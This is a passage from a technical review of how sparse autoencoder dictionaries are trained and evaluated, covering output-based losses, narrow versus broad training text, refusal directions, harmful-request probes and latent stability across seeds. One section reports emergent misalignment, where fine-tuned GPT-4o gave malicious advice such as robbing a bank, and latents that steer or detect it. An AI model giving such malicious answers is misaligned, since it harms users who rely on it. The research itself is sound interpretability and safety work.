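Fine-tuning the dictionary now looks like the better choice in most cases. In Karvonen's comparison on 25 million tokens, it slightly outperformed adapters throughout the model and clearly outperformed adapters placed only after the dictionary. However, his adapters had rank 16, and Chen and colleagues found that higher ranks did better. The case for adapters is stronger when researchers splice in several dictionaries at once to trace how latents in one layer affect those in another. With seven dictionaries in Llama 3.1 8B, the next-token loss was 7.83, too high to be useful for studying the model, and adapters reduced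 it to 2.78. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the traced connections also hold in the original model.

### Selecting latents by their effect

Olmo and colleagues keep the reconstruction loss and change which latents a TopK dictionary uses. Instead of ranking latents by score alone, their gradient SAE ranks latent $i$ by

$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\big|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big|\right),$$

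where $z_i$ is the latent's usual score, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ the model's next-token loss. The product of $z_i$ and the gradient term estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000 because the gradients are tiny.

Suppose one latent has a score of 5 and a gradient term of 0.00001, and another has a score of 2 and a gradient term of 0.0001. Their ranking values are $5 \times 2 = 10$ and $2 \times 11 = 22$, so the second latent ranks higher because it is more influential, despite its lower score. The decoder still uses its original score of 2. Because only selected latents receive updates, training gradually fills the dictionary with influential directions.

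On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK dictionaries and raised the model's loss slightly less. At an L0 of 32, 34% of the gradient SAEs' latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end dictionaries. Three people who didn't know which dictionary each latent came from found gradient and TopK latents similarly interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less so.

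The largest difference was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added each latent's direction to the activation and measured the change in probability of the tokens it pointed towards most. The average increase was over five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, with less effect on other tokens. The strongest latents of each type had similar effects, but gradient SAEs had fewer latents with no effect. This is evidence for the importance argument, which Lee and Heimersheim's tests of end-to-end dictionaries had not provided. However, the measure favours latents that promote particular tokens directly. A latent that helps the model decide whether to refuse a request might act through several later layers and score badly.

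Gradient SAEs also select their latents using information the model doesn't have, because the gradient comes from the next-token loss, which depends on the token that actually comes next. After "The capital of France is", a different set of latents could be active depending on whether the text continues with "Paris" or "a". This gives gradient SAEs an advantage over TopK when the two are compared on next-token loss, because they can keep the latents that matter for the right answer. It also makes them awkward to use while a model is generating text, because there is no next token yet. The steering results don't have this problem, since they use only the finished decoder directions.

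### Preserving what a probe can read

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) trains dictionaries so that simple linear classifiers, or probes, work equally well on the original activations and on the reconstructions. For a batch of activations $X$, let $K_X$ be the matrix that turns any list of target values into the predictions of the best regularised linear probe on $X$. The loss is the usual reconstruction error plus a penalty for differences between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{X}}$, where $\hat{X}$ is the reconstruction of $X$. It has no term for the model's output.

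The penalty reduces the priority of very large directions. In a simplified version of the problem, omitting a direction with total squared size $s$ across the batch costs

$$s \;\text{ under squared error}, \qquad \left(\frac{s}{s+c}\right)^2 \;\text{ under the new penalty},$$

where $c$ depends on the probe's regularisation. If one direction has $s = c$ and another has $s = 100c$, squared error counts the larger one 100 times as much. The new penalty gives costs of 0.25 and 0.98, a ratio of about 4. Once a probe can easily read a direction, making it larger adds almost nothing.

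Deshpande trained three pairs of dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with the two in each pair differing only in the penalty. The dictionaries with the new penalty reduced the distortion of probe predictions by about 11% without worsening reconstruction. They also reduced the KL divergence of the model's output on web text by 1–3%, although training had not used the output. But on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary", their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower in all three pairs. A dictionary that better preserves the model's predictions on average can therefore still do more damage to a particular behaviour.

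The penalty can also favour a chosen family of targets. On synthetic data, this reduced distortion for that family by a median of 25%, but Deshpande did not test it on a real language model's behaviour.

Other methods train directly on task labels. Deshpande cites Guided SAE, which assigns labelled concepts to particular latents, and ClassifSAE, which trains a classifier together with the dictionary. *ClasSAE* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. Adding a loss based on the image's class lowered variance explained from 0.973 to 0.934. With shuffled labels it was 0.977, so the drop came from the class information itself. Labels are a narrower target than the model's output, but they give the correct answer, which may differ from the model's. A dictionary trained on them could therefore learn to solve the task better than the model does.

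### Combining narrow text with an output loss

None of these experiments trains a dictionary on narrow text to preserve the model's output, the combination that looked most promising in the invented example with three features. Others may have tried it, and testing it with Karvonen's method takes little compute. A researcher could fine-tune four copies of one general dictionary, two on broad text and two on domain text, using the KL term for one of each pair and the same number of tokens for all four.

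The version trained on broad text with the KL term would be an essential control. If reconstruction-trained dictionaries share a simple error, a KL fine-tune should shrink the gap on chemistry text even if its training data contains no chemistry. Without this control, a researcher could mistake a general correction for the discovery of chemical features. Testing the behaviour itself would be just as important, since the average KL divergence can improve while a behaviour gets worse.

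A short fine-tune might also be the wrong way to find missing concepts. A concept that appears once in ten thousand tokens of domain text would appear about 2,500 times in 25 million tokens, but fine-tuning seems mainly to adjust existing latents. In the earlier textbook experiment, a short fine-tune on domain text improved reconstruction without adding recognisable domain latents. An add-on dictionary trained with an output loss would have new latents, but if the general dictionary still had its simple error, the add-on could lower its loss by using them to correct that error. It would probably be better to fine-tune the general dictionary on broad text first, then freeze it and train the add-on on the domain.

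## Tests on particular behaviours

Researchers can set a clearer test for a named behaviour than for a domain such as physics. They can check whether any latents track the behaviour or change it, whereas nobody has a list of the latents a physics dictionary ought to contain. Most of these tests vary the training text and keep the usual reconstruction loss, so they provide evidence about training on narrow text but not about output losses.

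### A task with known variables

Indirect object identification is the task of completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom threw a ball to", where the next word should be "Anna". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 small performs this task. Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where it first appeared. Later heads use this information to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one. Three variables therefore describe each prompt: the name to predict, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names first appear. Changing the example to "When Tom and Anna reached the park, Tom threw a ball to" changes only the order.

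Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used these variables to build a supervised dictionary, whose directions come from labels. For each value of each variable, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average $\bar{a}$. An activation from the first sentence is then approximately

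$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{predict Anna}} + u_{\text{repeat Tom}} + u_{\text{Anna first}}.$$

To change the name the model should predict, the researchers subtracted one direction from the activation and added another. They then compared the model's prediction with its prediction when the whole activation came from a prompt containing the new name. With the supervised dictionary, the two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time in every test, and this was the benchmark for the SAEs.

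Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the 64-dimensional activations of the attention heads involved. The task dictionaries had 1,024 latents and were trained on 20,000 prompts of this one type. The broad dictionaries had 8,192 latents and were trained on 250 million activations from OpenWebText.

An SAE's latents have no labels, so an algorithm chose which ones to edit. Let $a_s$ be the original activation and $a_t$ the activation from the prompt with the new name. The algorithm looks for a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $A$ to add, with at most $k$ latents in total, that minimise

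$$\Big\|\,a_s - \sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i d_i + \sum_{i\in A}\beta_i d_i - a_t\Big\|_2.$$

Here $d_i$ is a latent's decoder direction, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its strengths in the original and the new prompt. The test is lenient because the algorithm can choose different latents for every prompt, so a dictionary could pass without having one consistent latent for "Anna".

With two to six changes, the task dictionaries could switch the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name to predict. The results for the repeated name were mostly unclear, because an unedited model often gave the right prediction anyway. The broad dictionaries often needed 32 or more changes to have a detectable effect. Edits that large often removed nearly everything the dictionary had reconstructed, which is not much different from swapping in the other activation.

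Makelov and colleagues also trained task dictionaries with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These performed much worse than the ordinary task dictionaries and about as well as the broad ones. On this test, directions learned from web text were no more useful than random directions with an encoder fitted to the task.

The two kinds of dictionary differed in size and tuning as well as in training text. The task dictionaries took so little compute to train that Makelov and colleagues could tune them much more thoroughly. They chose each task dictionary's sparsity penalty and stopping point partly by how well it preserved the model's performance on the task. They didn't tune the broad dictionaries this way, and between 20% and 90% of those dictionaries' latents were dead or almost never active. Broad dictionaries with fewer active latents did better on the task even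 when they recovered less of the model's loss on web text, so tuning them for the task might have narrowed the gap.

Makelov and colleagues found latents for particular names and positions in both the broad and the task dictionaries, and these agreed with what earlier work had found about each head. The standard was looser for the broad dictionaries, where a latent could count as interpretable if it responded to any of up to 30 names, compared with 10 for the task dictionaries. The broad dictionaries' main weakness was still in control, because changing a few of the latents that corresponded to the variables wasn't enough to change the model's answer.

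### Missing names and split variables

The task dictionaries learned latents for many of the names to predict but for few of the repeated names, over a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. This is a problem because one attention head uses both names to determine where it attends, and removing either from its activations changes the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount.

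Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. They suspected it happened because the supervised directions for the names to predict were slightly longer than those for the repeated names. To test this, they shrank the longer directions in the activations and trained new dictionaries. The more they shrank them, the more latents the dictionaries learned for the repeated names.

This is the real case closest to the invented example in which squared error favoured a large feature over a more influential one. Here the two variables had similar influence, but a small difference in size was enough for the larger to crowd out the smaller. Training on narrower text can't correct this, because both names are in every prompt. A loss based on the model's output is a more natural remedy.

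The order of the names caused the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the dictionaries split it among ten or more latents, each active on a small group of prompts with no obvious meaning. Similar latents appeared with other random seeds and other training prompts more often than expected by chance, so overfitting does not fully explain the splitting. Makelov and colleagues reproduced it in a toy model whose activations come from two round clouds of points. An SAE with enough randomly placed latents had a lower loss than one with a single latent for each cloud. They showed that such solutions exist for any strength of the L1 penalty, even with unlimited data.

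A dictionary with many latents and little to represent is therefore particularly at risk of splitting a single variable into meaningless pieces. A small dictionary trained on narrow text may instead merge features, as earlier sections described.

SAEs compared better with supervised features in later work. The conference version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports that newer types such as Gated and TopK SAEs are competitive with supervised features for control. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* describes the first evaluations as mostly exploratory and not designed to get the best performance from SAEs. Part of the original shortfall therefore came from the ReLU architecture and its L1 penalty. It is unclear how much of the advantage of training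 on task text rather than web text would remain if both kinds of dictionary used a newer architecture.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier tried the same task on Pythia-410M, using a dictionary trained on only about 7 million activations from broad text. Changing a few of its latents moved the model's predictions towards the target more effectively than changing principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Principal components are a weak baseline, found without labels. The dictionaries of Makelov and colleagues did worse than a stronger baseline of labelled directions built for the task.

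### Refusal in web text and chat

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, made a much better matched comparison. They trained two ReLU dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings, one on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chat models. They formatted the Pile's web text as if a user had typed it, so both training sets contained the markers that separate turns in a chat.

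Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text:

| Training text | L0 on chat | Variance explained on chat | L0 on web text | Variance explained on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 71 | 74.2% |
| Web | 75 | 75.4% | 63 | 80.8% |

The chat dictionary was better on chat by about as much as it was worse on web text, so neither dictionary was better overall. Splicing the chat dictionary into the model raised its loss on chat by 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the web dictionary.

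The test of behaviour used the refusal direction, which earlier research had linked to whether a chat model refuses a request. It is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, taken at the last token before the model's reply. A dictionary's version of the direction comes from the same difference between its reconstructions:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\big(\bar{f}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{\text{harmless}}\big).$$

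The decoder's bias cancels, so only the latents contribute. The chat dictionary's $\hat{r}$ was much closer to $r$, both in direction and in relative squared error, $\|r-\hat{r}\|_2^2 / \|r\|_2^2$.

Kissane and colleagues then measured how many latents are needed to reconstruct $r$ well. They took the $k$ latents whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless instructions and fitted new coefficients to minimise the reconstruction error. With one latent, the smallest possible relative error is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the latent's decoder direction and $r$. A cosine of 0.7, for instance, would leave about half of $r$'s squared length unexplained. The web dictionary needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct $r$ better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did.

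They also read the passages that most strongly activated the top three latents in each dictionary. In the chat dictionary, one latent was active at the end of harmful requests, another at the end of harmful requests that were often sexual, and the third at the end of harmless ones. In the web dictionary, one was active mostly at the end of the assistant's replies, another on line breaks, often in text about chemistry, and the third at the end of harmless instructions. Only the third had a clear connection to the task. The web dictionary also had a latent for references to harm, but it responded to words such as "bomb" wherever they occurred, not specifically to requests.

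Harmful requests probably lack a latent of their own because they are rare in the training data and the dictionary has only about 32,000 latents. Web text often mentions harm but rarely contains someone asking for help with it. Templeton and colleagues gave the same explanation for why their dictionaries lacked latents for some boroughs and chemical elements.

Position may matter as well as topic. The refusal direction comes from a marker at the end of a user's turn. In the reformatted web text, that marker followed ordinary documents, so the web dictionary was rarely trained on activations from a model preparing to answer a request. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but training a third dictionary on conversations without harmful requests could. If that dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction nearly as well, the chat format would account for most of the benefit.

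### The effect of the text and the effect of the model

Chat data and chat models usually go together, so Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They used the same chat and web text and the same settings. They then tested how well each of the four dictionaries could reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction.

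The dictionary trained on the base model with chat text did better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and one of its latents was closer to the refusal direction than any in the other dictionary. This is surprising because the base model's dictionary was not trained on any activations from the model it was tested on. The base model must already have represented something close to the refusal direction when it processed conversations, and the web text provided too little training signal for the chat model's dictionary to learn it.

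A dictionary trained on about 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without any replies, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web dictionary, which was trained on four times as much text.

These results are good evidence that training a dictionary on the right text can matter more than training it on the right model, at least for one small model and one direction. Kissane and colleagues list the main limitations. They trained only one ReLU dictionary for each combination, without varying the sparsity penalty or the random seed. A much wider web dictionary might also have contained the missing latents.

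A compact reconstruction also doesn't fully explain the behaviour. A latent that nearly matches the refusal direction confirms that the dictionary found something researchers already knew about. The split between general requests and often sexual ones is more informative because the refusal direction doesn't separate them, but this split is based on a quick reading of the most active examples.

A reader commenting on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* asked what would happen if the training text contained only signs of refusal. The reply was a guess that a dictionary of the same width would split features into inconvenient combinations. The splitting of name order in the GPT-2 experiments suggests this guess is right.

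### Harmful requests and linear probes

Reconstructing a known direction is useful mainly as a check on the dictionary. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from a more practical test, in which dictionaries were used to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model complied.

The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation, and another 3,850 from different sources to test how well each detector worked on unfamiliar material. They made the task harder by disguising some harmful requests and placing others inside harmless ones, such as a question about how many words a text contains. The test prompts used disguises and harmless framings that did not appear in training.

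Smith and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their baseline, a linear probe on the original activations, reached 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

No dictionary matched this. Probes using a single latent from Gemma Scope were much worse and couldn't fit the training prompts. Probes using about 5 to 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but still fell behind on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

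The Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, like the web dictionary for Qwen. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on real conversations that included the model's replies. This clearly improved the single-latent probes and generally improved those with several latents. They report that fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

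A second measurement suggests a smaller benefit. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the dictionaries' full reconstructions, which shows how much of the relevant information survives when every active latent can contribute. The table gives the drop in performance compared with a probe on the original activations.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
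|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, fine-tuning recovered 0.009 of the 0.048 that the general dictionary had lost, or about 19%. On familiar prompts, the loss was tiny before fine-tuning and slightly larger after it. If fine-tuning closed half the gap for probes on a few latents but only a fifth for probes on the whole reconstruction, its main effect was probably to concentrate information the dictionary already had rather than to restore what was missing.

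### Why chat data closed only part of the gap

Smith and colleagues tried several other ways of using chat data. They trained dictionaries on it from scratch, restarted fine-tuning from an earlier point so that the total number of steps matched, and reset some of the latents so they could learn new concepts. None of these had a consistent advantage in probing. They also added the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning text, repeated different numbers of times, and saw no significant effect.

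This last result doesn't fit the frequency argument well. If the dictionary lacked a latent for harmful intent only because such requests were rare, repeating thousands of examples should have helped. The experiments may be too noisy to detect a modest effect, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Or harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts rather than a single feature of the model. A linear probe can weigh all of those concepts at once, but a small set of latents can't. A dictionary could then represent the model's concepts correctly and still perform worse than the probe.

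The probe also had an advantage by design, since it was trained on labels for exactly what it had to detect. A dictionary is supposed to help find things nobody thought to label, and here it revealed that two of the team's datasets differed in ways unrelated to harm. For example, only the harmless set contained questions, and a latent for question marks separated the two sets very well. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before comparing the methods, which probably made the linear probe generalise better too.

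Even this use may not require a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods were about as good at exposing accidental patterns and poor-quality data. Their summary of the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that probes on SAE latents don't consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions, and that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. For a behaviour less related to safety, recognising whether a question can be answered, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* similarly reports that probes on Gemma 2's residual stream outperformed dictionary latents within each domain, while the latents transferred inconsistently to other domains.

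### A dictionary with extra biology text

Anthropic's results on a similar problem are more favourable to targeting. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They compared classifiers trained on dictionary latents with classifiers trained on the original activations, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries' training data included extra synthetic text about biology.

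For each latent, Bricken and colleagues took the highest value anywhere in the prompt. The latents then did as well as the original activations on the synthetic test sets, or slightly better. On prompts written by people, the original activations did slightly better in the test on Claude 3 Sonnet. Taking the highest value gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents as the last token alone, and the researchers suspect that this may cause overfitting to synthetic prompts.

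The classifier on latents had its clearest advantage on a test set made by translating one of the synthetic sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into computer encodings. Its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on activations, which means it ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one about 4% of the time instead of 10%. The dictionary was trained on a mix that was 90% biology, but the comparison was with raw activations, so the figures don't show how much the biology text contributed.

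A separate comparison isolates the effect of the training text. Adding biology data to the dictionary's training mix improved classification on every test set except the one written by people. The added text, the classifier's training prompts and all the other test sets were synthetic, so part of the improvement may come from the dictionary better representing how synthetic prompts about biology are written. One latent illustrates this risk, since it responded to instructions about academic formatting but had become a strong sign of harmlessness in the synthetic data.

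A classifier trained only on the error, the part of the input that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, did about as well as one trained on the latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty could explain this, because it weakens the latents, leaving a small copy of each feature in the error. Whatever the cause, a classifier that works well on latents doesn't show that the dictionary has captured most of what the model represents about the topic.

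Bricken and colleagues conclude that the original activations are a strong baseline and may be preferable when accuracy matters most. Neither they nor Smith and colleagues found that targeting made dictionaries reliably better than a simple probe on ordinary prompts. In the Google experiments, targeting closed between a fifth and a half of the gap, depending on the measure. In the Anthropic experiments, the gap was small on synthetic prompts, and the extra text didn't help on the human-written set, where improvement was most needed.

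### Misaligned personas in a broad dictionary

The best counterexample to targeting comes from an OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Asked for quick ways to make money, one such model suggested robbing a bank.

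The behaviour appears in a chat model after unusual training, so it seems a natural case for a targeted dictionary. Wang and colleagues instead trained a dictionary with 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They reasoned that the representations behind this kind of generalisation probably form during pretraining. They then applied the dictionary to the chat model before and after it had learned to give bad advice:

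1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and measured how much each latent's average activity had increased.
2. They ranked the latents by the average increase over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each latent's decoder direction to the original model's activations and measured how malicious its answers became.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effects, limiting the strength of each intervention so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

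Adding these directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them from the misaligned models made their answers less malicious. The most effective latent represented what Wang and colleagues call a toxic persona. It was active in all the misaligned models they examined, and its average activity distinguished those models from the well-behaved ones. In some cases it indicated misalignment before their ordinary tests found any.

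This is stronger evidence than most results for targeted dictionaries provide, because the latents tracked a behaviour, changed it in both directions, and worked across models fine-tuned on different topics. Choosing the best ten latents out of a thousand will exaggerate their measured strength somewhat, since luck affects which ones score highest. But this selection is unlikely to explain effects that appear in several models and reverse when the sign of the intervention is reversed.

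### When broad text was enough

The outcomes differed partly because OpenAI's dictionary was larger, with 64 times as many latents as the web dictionary for Qwen. If every latent were live, Templeton and colleagues' rule for Claude 3 Sonnet would give a concept an even chance of getting its own latent if it appeared about once in 33,000 tokens for the Qwen dictionary, and once in 2.1 million for OpenAI's. The rule may not hold exactly for other models, but it suggests that OpenAI could find much rarer concepts without changing the training text.

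The concept may also have been less rare. Ordinary text is full of unpleasant characters and people who give terrible advice, so a dictionary can learn a toxic persona without seeing any conversations with an assistant. By contrast, the end of a harmful request, just before an assistant's reply, hardly occurs outside chat data. Even if a behaviour looks specific to chat models, broad text should therefore be enough to learn its features if the behaviour reuses something common in pretraining text.

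Wang and colleagues could also compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, so they needed to examine only about one latent in every 2,100. Someone studying why an unmodified model refuses a request has no such pair to compare, and might never find the relevant latents in a dictionary of that size.

Their detection task was also easier because they could average a latent's activity over 44 prompts to tell a misaligned model from a normal one, which cancels much of the noise. Smith and colleagues wanted a detector that classified each prompt separately. A latent that is excellent for identifying a misaligned model could still be mediocre at detecting a harmful request.

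Safe-SAIL searches for safety latents without an altered model for comparison. Weng and colleagues treat safety as a domain of low-frequency concepts. They cut the cost of interpretation by 55% by testing descriptions on segments of text. They also provide a measure for identifying promising dictionaries, so instead of choosing narrower text, researchers could train several dictionaries and select the one with the most detailed safety latents. A missing latent in one ready-made dictionary is therefore weak evidence that broad text is inadequate, because another dictionary might have it.

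### What a matched comparison would need

Success with a broad dictionary doesn't show that a targeted one would have done worse. A chat-trained dictionary with 2.1 million latents might have found more specific personas, or a much smaller one might have found the same toxic persona with far less compute. Successes with targeted dictionaries can also overstate the benefit of targeting. Kissane and colleagues chose refusal after a web dictionary had given poor results. When researchers pick a case because one dictionary failed, a replacement will tend to look better even if it was trained on the same text, because some of the original failure was probably bad luck. Training a few more web dictionaries with new random seeds would show how large this effect is.

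Dictionaries being compared should also be the same size. If a test picks the best single latent, a larger dictionary is more likely to contain one that scores well by chance. Differences in size make it harder to compare results across studies whose dictionaries range from about a thousand latents to over two million.

Random baselines are a useful check on all these tests. In the GPT-2 experiments, comparison with a frozen random decoder showed how little control the broad dictionaries gave. Good reconstruction can't replace such a check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four types of dictionary tested on synthetic data with known features recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

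Controlling for the topic is harder. A dictionary trained on chat that does better on refusal may also do better on every other behaviour in chat. Testing it on several behaviours, including some unrelated to harm, would show whether the chat data helped with refusal in particular or only made the dictionary better suited to conversations.

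## Stability and transfer beyond the training text

A dictionary trained on chemistry papers may reconstruct a model's activations on those papers well but represent its activations on other text poorly. Its latents could be unreliable even for chemistry if they depend on the random weights that training started from. Few researchers have checked targeted dictionaries for either problem. Most of the evidence comes from general dictionaries, whose latents are less reproducible than you would expect from their reconstruction scores.

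### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which matches each latent in one dictionary to a different latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same match and both similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

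The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents by this fairly lenient standard. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). In fact, about 35% were. Some latents therefore reappear in nearly every run, while many others appear in only one.

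A latent without a match can still be easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 in an automated test. The latent paired with it in the other run was active on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose picked their examples to show this contrast. Matched latents scored higher on average, but many unmatched ones also had good descriptions, so a single run can miss patterns that another run finds.

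These percentages are the baseline for judging a targeted dictionary. If two chemistry dictionaries shared 40% of their latents, that would not be evidence that chemistry text makes latents unstable. The baseline also depends on the dictionary's design and training. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more be active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. A domain dictionary is often small, which should raise its overlap, and trained on little text, which should lower it. To isolate the effect of the text, a researcher would need two general dictionaries with the same architecture, size, L0 and number of training tokens as the domain dictionaries.

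### Which latents fail to reappear

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of runs, much higher than the 42% for Pythia. The two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders, so neither figure is a general baseline.

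The unstable latents tended to be rarer and to respond to surface features of the text. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions and in 11% of those for stable latents. This is worrying for targeted dictionaries, which are meant to find rare concepts. Such latents might become more stable in domain text, but nobody seems to have tested this.

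Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, far more text than most domains can provide.

Removing unstable latents did little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, and the model's loss still rose much less than when they removed the stable ones. However, the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a large effect on a rare behaviour.

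The unstable latents covered similar regions of activation space in different runs but divided them up differently, so they were not random. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is because many different sets of directions can describe that plane about equally well.

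A classifier that combines many latents from a targeted dictionary may work equally well with any of these sets. Someone who wants to name one latent and switch it off has a bigger problem, because the next training run may not learn it. Narrow text could make this worse if its activations vary in fewer dimensions, leaving more features crowded together.

Seed matching can also detect a failure that interpretability scores do not reveal. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across runs, but the latents' descriptions could still score highly.

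Limited evidence suggests that the choice of training text affects a dictionary's stability. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues, who argue that outside datasets can be partly unfamiliar to the model being studied. Training on text generated by the model itself made dictionaries agree better across seeds. By the same reasoning, a specialised corpus that is largely unfamiliar to a small model might produce a less stable dictionary than web text.

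One possible remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the result. The combined dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Small domain dictionaries would need little enough compute to make this practical, but the selection might discard the rare latents these dictionaries were trained to find.

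### How much text reproducible latents need

A domain corpus is often small. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* measured the effect by training dictionaries on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of web text and matching each to a dictionary trained on 500 million. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, in percent. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, and "shared" means both similarities were also above 0.7. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token.

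| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76 | 28 | 67 | 2 |
| 25 million | 83 | 41 | 80 | 17 |
| 50 million | 85 | 47 | 83 | 29 |

The BatchTopK dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens recovered only about 0.7 percentage points less of the model's loss than those trained on 500 million. The lenient zero-ablation baseline understates this difference, but it still looks small given that only 2% of latents were shared. Having the same partner is a much weaker condition than being shared. For example, in one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, the latent from the smaller run was active on medical topics, especially cancer, and its partner on mathematical expressions and code.

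Independent runs may share even less than these percentages suggest. In two of the three example pairs the paper prints, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. With tens of thousands of positions, this would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope. Google's team told them that every dictionary in the suite started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers found such good matches between its layers.

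The paper's account of training also leaves some doubt about the cause of the mismatch. It states that each selected activation was used once and that every budget had the same number of training steps. But at the stated batch size of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for 500 million. If the smaller runs were that short, some of the mismatch comes from too little training, which repeating the text might fix.

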